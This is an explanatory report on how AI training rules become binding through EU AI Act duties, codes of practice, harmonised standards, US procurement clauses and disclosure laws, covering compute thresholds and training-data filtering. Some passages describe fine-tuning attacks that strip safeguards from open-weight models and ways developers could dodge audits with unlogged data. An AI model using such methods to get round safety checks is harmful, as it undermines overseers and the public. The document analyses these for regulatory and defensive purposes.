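# How new technical requirements for AI training become binding through standards, procurement and disclosure rules

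## What a training requirement is and what makes it binding

A training requirement is a rule about how a developer trains an AI model. It may concern the data, the scale of the training run, the method, or the behaviour the finished model must show. Such rules usually start as voluntary practices. Researchers find that a technique works (for example, that removing texts on biological weapons from the training data leaves a model less able to help with such weapons), and a few companies adopt it. The technique becomes binding only when a legislature, a regulator or a large customer requires it, often by borrowing a standards body's text.

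### How developers train a model

Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates, harmful content and sometimes examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The model then goes through pre-training, where it processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, whenever it makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

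In post-training, developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen datasets or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Then they build it into a product, often with a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. That filter is not part of training, so a developer can sometimes make a product behave as a law requires without changing the model.

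### What a requirement can govern

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets a mandatory standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers may use to train "high-risk" AI systems (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). These are systems that can do people serious harm, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The rules for listed uses of this kind apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

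Scale mostly serves to determine who has to follow the other rules. The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. This threshold helps identify the general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) whose providers have extra safety duties. In a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the experts who drafted guidance on those duties wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have them.

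The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they meet the EU AI Act, contains an example of a requirement about method. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to "appropriate" safety measures, and one of the eight examples listed is fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. A signatory may choose other measures if they are appropriate to its model.

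A requirement can also specify how an AI system must behave and let the developer choose how to achieve it. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth banned practice. A provider could comply by cleaning the training data, fine-tuning the model or filtering its outputs. How much such a rule affects training depends on how the provider releases the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter, so a developer who publishes the weights has to rely much more on training.

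### Kinds of rule, and what the rule-maker has to know

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by when they intervene in a firm's work, which can be when the firm plans, when it acts or when it produces results.

A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, names the technique firms must use. To write a good one, the regulator must understand how the technique leads to the result in every firm the rule covers, and be fairly confident that nothing better will turn up soon. Coglianese and Lazer consider this workable where firms operate alike and their technology is stable. Elsewhere, such a rule makes some firms spend too much and others too little, and it removes their reason to look for a cheaper method.

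A performance rule sets a measurable result and leaves the technique open. The regulator doesn't need to know how the result is achieved, but must be able to measure it accurately and at a bearable cost, which is difficult for AI. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows why a figure alone would not help much. A skin cancer app may be advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Someone has to choose the metric, weigh it against other metrics, pick representative test data and set the threshold, and each choice affects which errors count and who bears them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to lay down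 procedures and leave most of these choices to the provider. If they are right, Article 15 will operate as a management rule even though it is worded like a performance rule.

A management rule requires a firm to have and follow a process for finding and reducing risks. The US Department of Agriculture issued one for meat and poultry processors in 1996. Each firm must chart its production, find the points at which it can stop contamination, set its own limit at each point, monitor the limits, and keep records that inspectors may read. The plan needs no prior approval. This approach is attractive because the department does not have to know the right limit for every plant. But the department must still recognise an inadequate plan, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as good management is ambiguous. A management rule can also demand very little. A Massachusetts law, for example,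 requires firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry them out.

Disclosure rules require a firm to report information. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat them as a separate strategy. When the aim is to inform the public, they regard disclosure as the goal, which a regulator can pursue with any of the other types of rule. When the aim is to make managers pay attention to the harm their own firm does, they class disclosure as an elementary form of management rule. In both cases, the rule-maker needs to know less about the technique than it would to write a prescriptive rule, but it still has to know which facts are worth collecting and who will use them. Under the EU code, for example, signatories give a high-level description of a model's training method and data to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

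Coglianese and Crum argue that AI belongs mainly under management rules because AI tools vary too much and change too fast for a regulator to specify designs or even test results in advance. For example, a ban on racial variables would not end discrimination if the model could infer race from zip codes. They regard Article 9 of the AI Act, which calls for a "continuous iterative process" of risk management, as an existing example of the management approach. They accept narrow prescriptive rules where the hazard is well defined, such as requiring a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm. Their evidence that management rules reduce harm comes from other fields, and they have no comparable result for AI. Studies found less toxic air pollution after states adopted planning laws, and less foodborne illness after the food-safety rules.

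*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint about the same Act. It objects that the Act specifies governance and oversight processes in too much detail, because a requirement that works for credit scoring might be quite wrong for moderating content on a platform. Coglianese and Lazer had made much the same complaint about prescriptive rules and uniform performance rules, arguing that one rule fits some firms badly. The complaint also applies to a management rule if the legislator specifies the process so closely that the firm has little left to decide.

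The argument from variety is also weaker for the largest general-purpose models than for AI as a whole, because few firms build them and those firms go through broadly the same stages of training. The problem with prescriptive rules for these models is that development methods change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use. A rule written in 2024 that focused on pre-training would already miss much of what makes a new model more capable.

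### Degrees of legal force

A rule's type does not determine how binding it is. For example, "Remove material on biological weapons from the training data" can hold any of five positions without a change in wording.

A training requirement that appears only in a developer's internal policy is a company practice. The developer can drop it, and a regulator or customer who objects has no claim based on the policy alone.

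The same sentence could appear in a voluntary standard. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes an AI risk management framework that follows what Coglianese and Crum call a plan-do-check-act model. A firm can ignore such documents without breaking the law, but if it claims to follow one, outsiders have something to check it against.

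A contract term binds whoever signs the contract. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies, and the General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of many of them. GSA's first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert it in contracts for AI capabilities. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the revised language was due to take effect on 19 October 2026. If the sentence about biological weapons were in a clause like this, a seller that dropped it during the contract would be in breach, but a developer that sold nothing to the government could ignore it.

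European product law also uses a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 of the AI Act presumes that a system or model that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who then have to disprove conformity. The standard remains voluntary. If it called for data filtering, a firm that declined to filter its data could still try to show by other means that it had met the law, but without the presumption. This is still hypothetical for general-purpose models, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards on them.

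A developer has no such choice under a direct legal duty. If the Act itself contained the sentence, a developer within its scope would break the law by not filtering, however good its other safeguards were. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a maximum fine of 15 million euros for breaching the Act's existing duties on high-risk systems.

The EU code of practice falls between these positions. Signing is voluntary, yet the Commission accepts adherence as a way for signatories to show compliance with the Act, and in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* it promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. This is more than an ordinary voluntary standard offers, but only a harmonised standard carries the presumption of conformity. According to the code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is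 not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Filtering training data already has a weaker form of this intermediate status, since it is another of the code's eight examples of safety measures.

The positions above are ordered by how far the law itself backs the text. That order is a poor guide to how much each one changes behaviour. A company with large federal sales may respond more to a contract term than to a statutory duty that no regulator has yet enforced.

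### The five routes

Different bodies enforce different rules against developers. In the EU, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among those powers. A US federal customer relies on its contract. Under the June draft of the GSA clause, a contractor that lost its contract for breaking certain terms could also owe decommissioning costs, up to a cap, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. In the American states, the enforcer is usually the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue a company under state law.

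| Route | Who decides | Whom it reaches | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Standards bodies write the text; a government or legislature gives it legal effect | Firms that adopt the standard, or all firms under a law that makes it mandatory | Loss of the presumption or other legal benefit; a penalty if a law makes the standard mandatory |
| Code of practice (EU) | Independent experts draft it; the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess it | Providers of general-purpose models that sign | The provider must show compliance another way; the Commission can enforce the underlying duty |
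| Government purchasing | OMB sets policy; GSA and other agencies write the terms | Firms that sell to the government, and subcontractors where the terms extend to them | Termination of the contract, sometimes with costs |
| Disclosure laws | Legislatures, including those of US states | Developers above a threshold that the law sets | Court action and civil penalties, usually at the suit of a state attorney general in the US |
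| Regulators' powers | Legislatures grant them; the regulator chooses when to use them | Any firm within the law's scope, whether or not it signed anything | Demands for information, orders, fines or recalls |

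## Turning a research result into a rule that can be checked

Researchers can show that a technique works by testing it on their own models. A rule-maker who wants to require the technique also needs a definition, so that developers know what counts as using it, and evidence that the effect carries over to other models. Someone must also choose a metric, set a threshold and write a test procedure. The developer has to keep evidence that an outsider can examine, because nobody outside the company watches the training. According to Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, any standard rests on the assumption that independent parties can apply the method and get consistent results.

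Training compute meets nearly all of these needs, although it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data addresses a danger directly but meets far fewer of these needs.

### Training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of floating-point operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

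For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ used in US laws, so the same training run can bring extra duties in the EU and none under the US thresholds. The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula must use the number of active parameters.

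The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

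#### Why lawmakers started with compute

Compute was the first training quantity written into law, and a US federal reporting duty, since revoked, also used it. The European Commission used compute because it could not write a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can also work out the figure before training ends, while a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. This lets the EU AI Act require early notice. According to the Commission, a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

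Combining size and data matters because a limit on parameters alone can include a model that took less compute to train and miss one that took more. One commercial model that the Commission examined had 3.8 billion parameters and took about 7.5×10²² FLOP to train. Another had only 600 million parameters but took 1.3×10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

Rules based on compute thresholds also left out most firms. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission described models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as the work of "a handful of companies".

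The exact numbers are judgement calls. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³, as its main sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The consultation version proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. The Commission says it raised the threshold because several of the example models below 10²³ came from universities and research non-profits, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

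#### What counts towards the total

The Act counts cumulative compute, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data (synthetic data is training material that a model produces). If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

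Providers may leave out safety tests, exploratory experiments, the training of reward models (which score outputs during reinforcement learning), and synthetic data that anyone can download. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to the synthetic-data rule. It argues that developers cannot feasibly isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic text that ends up in the final training mix. Counting discarded samples too partly solves this problem, because the provider need not trace which samples were kept. It doesn't determine how to divide the compute used to generate a dataset among several models trained on it.

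Estimates are allowed to be off by 30% in either direction, as long as the developer documents its method and assumptions. The 3.6×10²⁵ model would be over the 10²⁵ threshold even with an error that large. But a provider that reports 8×10²⁴ could have used 1.04×10²⁵ and still be within the margin, so an estimate can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

#### Modified models

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of a new one. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model above, the limit would be 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train all 400 billion parameters on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has "systemic risk" (the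 Act's label for models with extra safety duties) and 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

The limit is relative because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach it today. Anyone whose modification reaches the limit has to document only their own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, they also take on the safety duties for the modified model.

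#### The objection that compute no longer tracks capability

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and better hardware makes those operations cheaper. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve, but the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is fixed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The EU code's drafters had assumed only 5 to 15 providers, although one provider can have several models.

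The opposite error, missing a capable model, is more worrying. A distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability, but the compute used to train the parent is not counted. Computation while the model is in use is not counted either, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified it as a growing source of improvement. Compute is also a weaker proxy for risk than for capability, because the amount of compute is the same whether or not the training data contained instructions for growing a pathogen.

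Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to be among the most advanced. Its provider can argue that it is not, and the Commission can give a model below the threshold the same designation. Under Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must consider criteria such as the quality or size of the dataset and the kinds of input and output the model handles. It must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

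These answers depend on the Commission carrying them out. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Bertuzzi found in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The July text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

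The better argument for a compute threshold is that it only determines which firms must look for risks, and no available substitute is as easy to apply. A threshold that is too low makes some firms do unnecessary assessments. But if a capable model stays below the threshold, the Commission can designate it only after noticing it.

### Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of data filtering as a safeguard. It tests whether a model trained without certain biology material stays ignorant of it, even when someone later tries to teach it. The paper is a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

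#### Design and results

The team first had to define hazardous material. As a proxy, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A language model extracted keywords from 24,453 documents on the same subjects. The filter searched every training document for these keywords and flagged those with two or more. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then clear flagged documents that were harmless.

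The stronger version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with enough keywords, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training. The weaker version used the classifier and discarded 4.96% of the documents in that final phase. The full pipeline took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute for training the model.

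O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. By the formula above, training each model took about 2.3×10²² FLOP, which is below even the Commission's lower threshold.

The original test also needed correcting, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

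Circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards added after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It did about as well as filtering in ordinary tests but was less resistant to fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

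This attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Someone who did the same to a regulated model would therefore stay far below the threshold in the Commission's one-third rule. That rule can identify large new training efforts, but not small modifications that remove safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, and point out that the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. They leave open how much that difficulty would slow an attacker.

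#### Where filtering fails

A model that has not learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

Filtering training data also seems to work much better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Other teams found that removing toxic text sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere. If they are right, a rule requiring developers to filter "harmful content" would cover both scientific knowledge, where filtering works, and tendencies, where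 it could backfire.

The paper's models were small, handled only text and had no instruction training. The paper also states that its attacks set only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract.

#### What later work found

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the model matched one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

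The study also tested a concern from earlier work that a model may need to understand a topic to refuse questions about it. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

The study appeared about half a year after *Deep Ignorance*. A prescriptive rule based on the earlier paper might well have required developers to remove documents, which would have written the weaker method into law.

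Developers have published little about their own filters. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, and Chen and colleagues also found in 2025 that filtering documents was effective against knowledge about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues checked several developers' public statements and found that none of the developers gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged success. A rule-maker has good evidence from small models and proxy subjects, but therefore has to assume that the effect carries over to the models it most wants to regulate.

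*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes an alternative to deleting hazardous knowledge from a model. The developer trains the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker is present, and to refuse otherwise. The developer's own software inserts the marker, and the model still refuses if a user pastes it into a prompt. The paper acknowledges the danger if someone bypasses the mechanism. Anyone running published weights could do so as easily as they could leave out a filter. For a hosted model, the method might suit a company that wants to serve vetted biologists, but a rule requiring deletion would prohibit it.

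#### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose that a rule required a filter to catch 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flag no more than 1% of the rest. This sounds strict. Apply it to a collection of 10⁹ documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Discarded | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

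The developer would still train the model on 50,000 hazardous documents and would discard about 10 million harmless ones. About one in twelve discarded documents would be hazardous. Many of the others would probably be ordinary biology and medicine texts, because those most resemble the hazardous documents.

Whether 50,000 is too many depends on what the documents contain and how much a model can learn from each, and no study above gives a general answer. Rathi and Radford warn that a model may learn from just a few examples that the filter missed. They also found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove more, though this loses more data. *Deep Ignorance* took this approach with its strong filter, which would discard about 84 million documents from this collection if it removed the same share.

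A rule could instead limit the share of hazardous documents in a random sample of the filtered data, as Chinese rules do for unlawful content. But an inspector would learn little from such a sample when the hazard is rare. In the example, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten hazardous ones before filtering and, on average, 0.5 afterwards. The inspector could tell that someone had filtered the data, but would need a far larger sample to distinguish a filter that catches 95% of hazardous documents from one that catches 99%.

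The rule could instead set a maximum score for the finished model, without requiring the filter. That would make it a performance rule, and the dispute would then be about the test.

### What an outsider could verify afterwards

An outsider can check training compute by comparing two estimates, one based on the model's design and dataset size and the other on the data centre's usage records. If they differ by much more than the 30% margin, something is wrong. Providers must already document their computational resources and energy consumption for the AI Office, which can request the documentation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. A developer could still leave out a training run or falsify records, but would have to do so consistently in both sets of records.

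Filtering is harder to check. An assessor who has the filter's code can run it on labelled documents and measure how many it catches. This gives the two percentages in the example above, at least for the kinds of document in the assessor's collection. Material in another language, or that uses terms missing from the keyword list, may get past both the filter and the test. Having the code also doesn't prove that the developer ran it on all the data or used the same settings. Data added late in training could easily go unfiltered, since companies often assemble it separately.

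Logs can fill some of these gaps. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require documentation of where data came from and how the developer processed it. They also want tamper-resistant logs with synchronised timestamps for safety-relevant functions of a system in use. Equally reliable logs of a filtering run would show which files the filter read, when it read them, and how many documents it removed, but not whether it removed the right ones. Hazardous documents that the filter missed would appear as ordinary accepted files, so the assessor has to read samples of the kept data. The developer also writes the log, and can train on a second dataset without logging it.

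Inspecting the discarded documents would also help, but sharing them would give the recipient a ready-made collection of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the filtered-out data. An official assessor would probably have to examine such material on the developer's premises or under similar security.

Tests of the finished model come closest to measuring what the public cares about, which is what the model can do, but they are weak evidence of how it came to be that way. A low score on biology questions may mean that the model never learned the material, or that it learned it and a later stage of training suppresses it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the two cases were hard to tell apart from the outside, but fine-tuning revealed the difference. An assessor who wants to know whether the model really lacks the knowledge therefore needs its weights, or at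 least permission to fine-tune it, not just chat access. Even then, a pass means only that the particular attacks tried have failed. A model that passes a closed-book test may also still use dangerous text that a search tool finds.

No single kind of evidence is enough, but combining them makes cheating harder. If the code catches 95% of test documents and the logs record a plausible number of removals, but the model relearns the subject after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the assessor has good reason to ask about data missing from the logs.

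### Accuracy and robustness

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start with the behaviour that the finished system must show, but most of the work of making that behaviour measurable remains to be done.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Commission told the standards bodies to read "accuracy" in Article 15 as the system's ability to perform the task its designers intended, not as the share of correct predictions. Providers must list and justify the metrics they used, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for relevant groups of people. An assessor can check that this reasoning exists, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that does. In most cases the provider assesses its own conformity, so it also decides whether the result is good enough.

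A rule on robustness needs more details. To be testable, it would have to specify roughly how the input changes, which measure of performance is used, and how far that measure may fall as a result. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the first two "robustness to what" and "robustness of what", and finds that Article 15 leaves all three open. A technical report that the European bodies have adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do.

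How the blanks should be filled in depends on the product. In a filter that selects safe videos for children, wrongly excluding a harmless video matters less than letting a harmful one through. A shop that uses AI to spot thieves may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. Deliberately manipulated images are a serious threat to a self-driving car, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may have little reason to test for such attacks.

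Even with the blanks filled in, a test might not be repeatable, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore ask for stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random settings and take a baseline. It would then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changes, with confidence intervals. Providers could supply the test environment in a form that others can rerun. This would make two laboratories' figures comparable, but someone would still have to decide which figure is acceptable.

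Both papers propose dividing that work. General standards would define the methods, and standards for particular fields would adapt them. For example, a hospital triage tool would have to meet minimum detection rates, while a railway system would have quite different limits. This would let people who know the hazard set the numbers, but it would also require many more standards when the general ones are already late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standard on accuracy and robustness was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not yet gone out for public comment.

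## European harmonised standards

In 1985 the EU began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to harmonised standards, which private standards organisations write. The European Commission described this history in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act follows the same model for high-risk systems. Article 10, for example, requires providers to look for bias in their training data and correct it. It does not specify which tests to run or how much bias is acceptable, but a harmonised standard could specify both.

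The standards now in preparation apply only to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models. The developer of a large language model would have to deal with them if it also sold a high-risk product. They might also affect the developer indirectly, if a customer building such a product on the model wrote matching terms into the contract.

### How a requirement gets into a standard

The joint committee that drafts a standard has most of the control over its text. The Commission sets the subject beforehand and can reject the result afterwards, but it writes none of the text. The table shows who can change the text at each step, with dates for EN 18286, the quality management standard, which was the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure.

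| Step | EN 18286 | Who can insert a requirement | Who can strike one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, replaced June 2025 | The Commission | The Commission |
| Drafting | Until October 2025 | Experts in the joint committee | The same experts |
| Public enquiry | From October 2025 | The committee, if it accepts a comment | The committee, if it accepts a comment |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | Nobody | National standards bodies, by rejecting the whole text |
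| Assessment and citation | In force 14 October 2026 | The committee, if the Commission wants a revision | The Commission, by declining to cite all or part of the standard |
| After citation | | Nobody | The Commission, after an objection from the European Parliament or a member state |

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with a sample of the October 2025 draft, gives the date of the vote. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and names Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 as the legal act that cited the standard.

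#### The request

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), reference C(2025) 3871, also known as M/613. In it, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules).

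The Commission could have named a training technique in its request but did not. Its only instruction on data was that the two organisations cover everything in Article 10. Its general instructions also make a single compulsory technique unlikely, because a standard that cannot deal with every intended use must offer a range of solutions for the manufacturer to choose from.

The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the request defines as what people in the field accept as good practice, based on consolidated findings. This need not include research "still in an experimental stage". The committee could therefore leave out token-level data filtering, which Rathi and Radford tested only on small models. In most cases, a harmonised standard will probably require a technique only after companies have widely adopted it.

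#### Drafting

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. The need for consensus probably makes it easier to remove a demanding requirement than to include one.

Seven Commission officials sit on the committee as observers. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises how firms and authorities apply the Act. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write text. Their comments still matter because the Commission later decides whether to cite the result. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

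The Commission has the most influence over a standard when it can point to a conflict with the law. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it asked for a new standard on quality management because the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 had different goals and definitions from the Act. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a draft's technical content once the draft complies with the law. If JTC 21 chose a lenient test for bias that still satisfied Article 10, the Commission could not replace it with a stricter one.

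#### Enquiry and vote

During the public enquiry, anyone with an interest can comment on the draft through a national standards body. A researcher who wanted the standard on data to require a particular filter could propose it this way without sitting on the committee, JTC 21, which would decide whether to accept it. The national bodies then vote on the finished text, which they can accept or reject but not amend.

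#### Assessment and citation

The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request, using criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, specify reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. These demands are hard to meet together where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, because any figure in the standard would interpret that word.

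Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on both. The Commission could hardly object, since it had asked for a standard on how providers manage quality. But the first standard to pass is therefore a kind that the criteria generally discourage.

Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists what the standard does not cover. The presumption of conformity can cover only the requirements matched in this annex. EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management. A provider that follows it must still show that each system meets Articles 9 to 15, on matters such as risk, data, logging and accuracy.

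After the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short of the Act's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for handling data, including collecting, labelling and filtering it. EN 18286 describes the management system around those procedures. The standard is likely to affect how developers train their models much less than the claim "This standard changes everything" suggests in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

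Under the October 2025 draft, a provider begins by identifying every legal requirement that applies to its AI systems, from the first idea to retirement. It then writes a compliance strategy, which must include a strategy for managing data. For each essential requirement, it selects one or more ways to comply, which can be a cited harmonised standard, the Commission's common specifications, some other standard, or a solution of its own. In an example from the draft, a maker of AI fall detectors develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment.

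The draft also has clauses on design and development, verification and validation, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, and monitoring after sale. To verify that a system meets a requirement, the provider needs objective evidence, such as test results. Where fundamental rights are at stake, verification can include tests in real conditions, a review by independent experts, or consultation with people the system may affect.

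A company that trains software on past hiring decisions to sort job applications would need a strategy for managing that data, a procedure for developing the software, and evidence that it had checked the result. An auditor could compare these documents with what the company did. But a rule on which past decisions to exclude, or how well the data must represent different groups of applicants, would belong in the standard on datasets.

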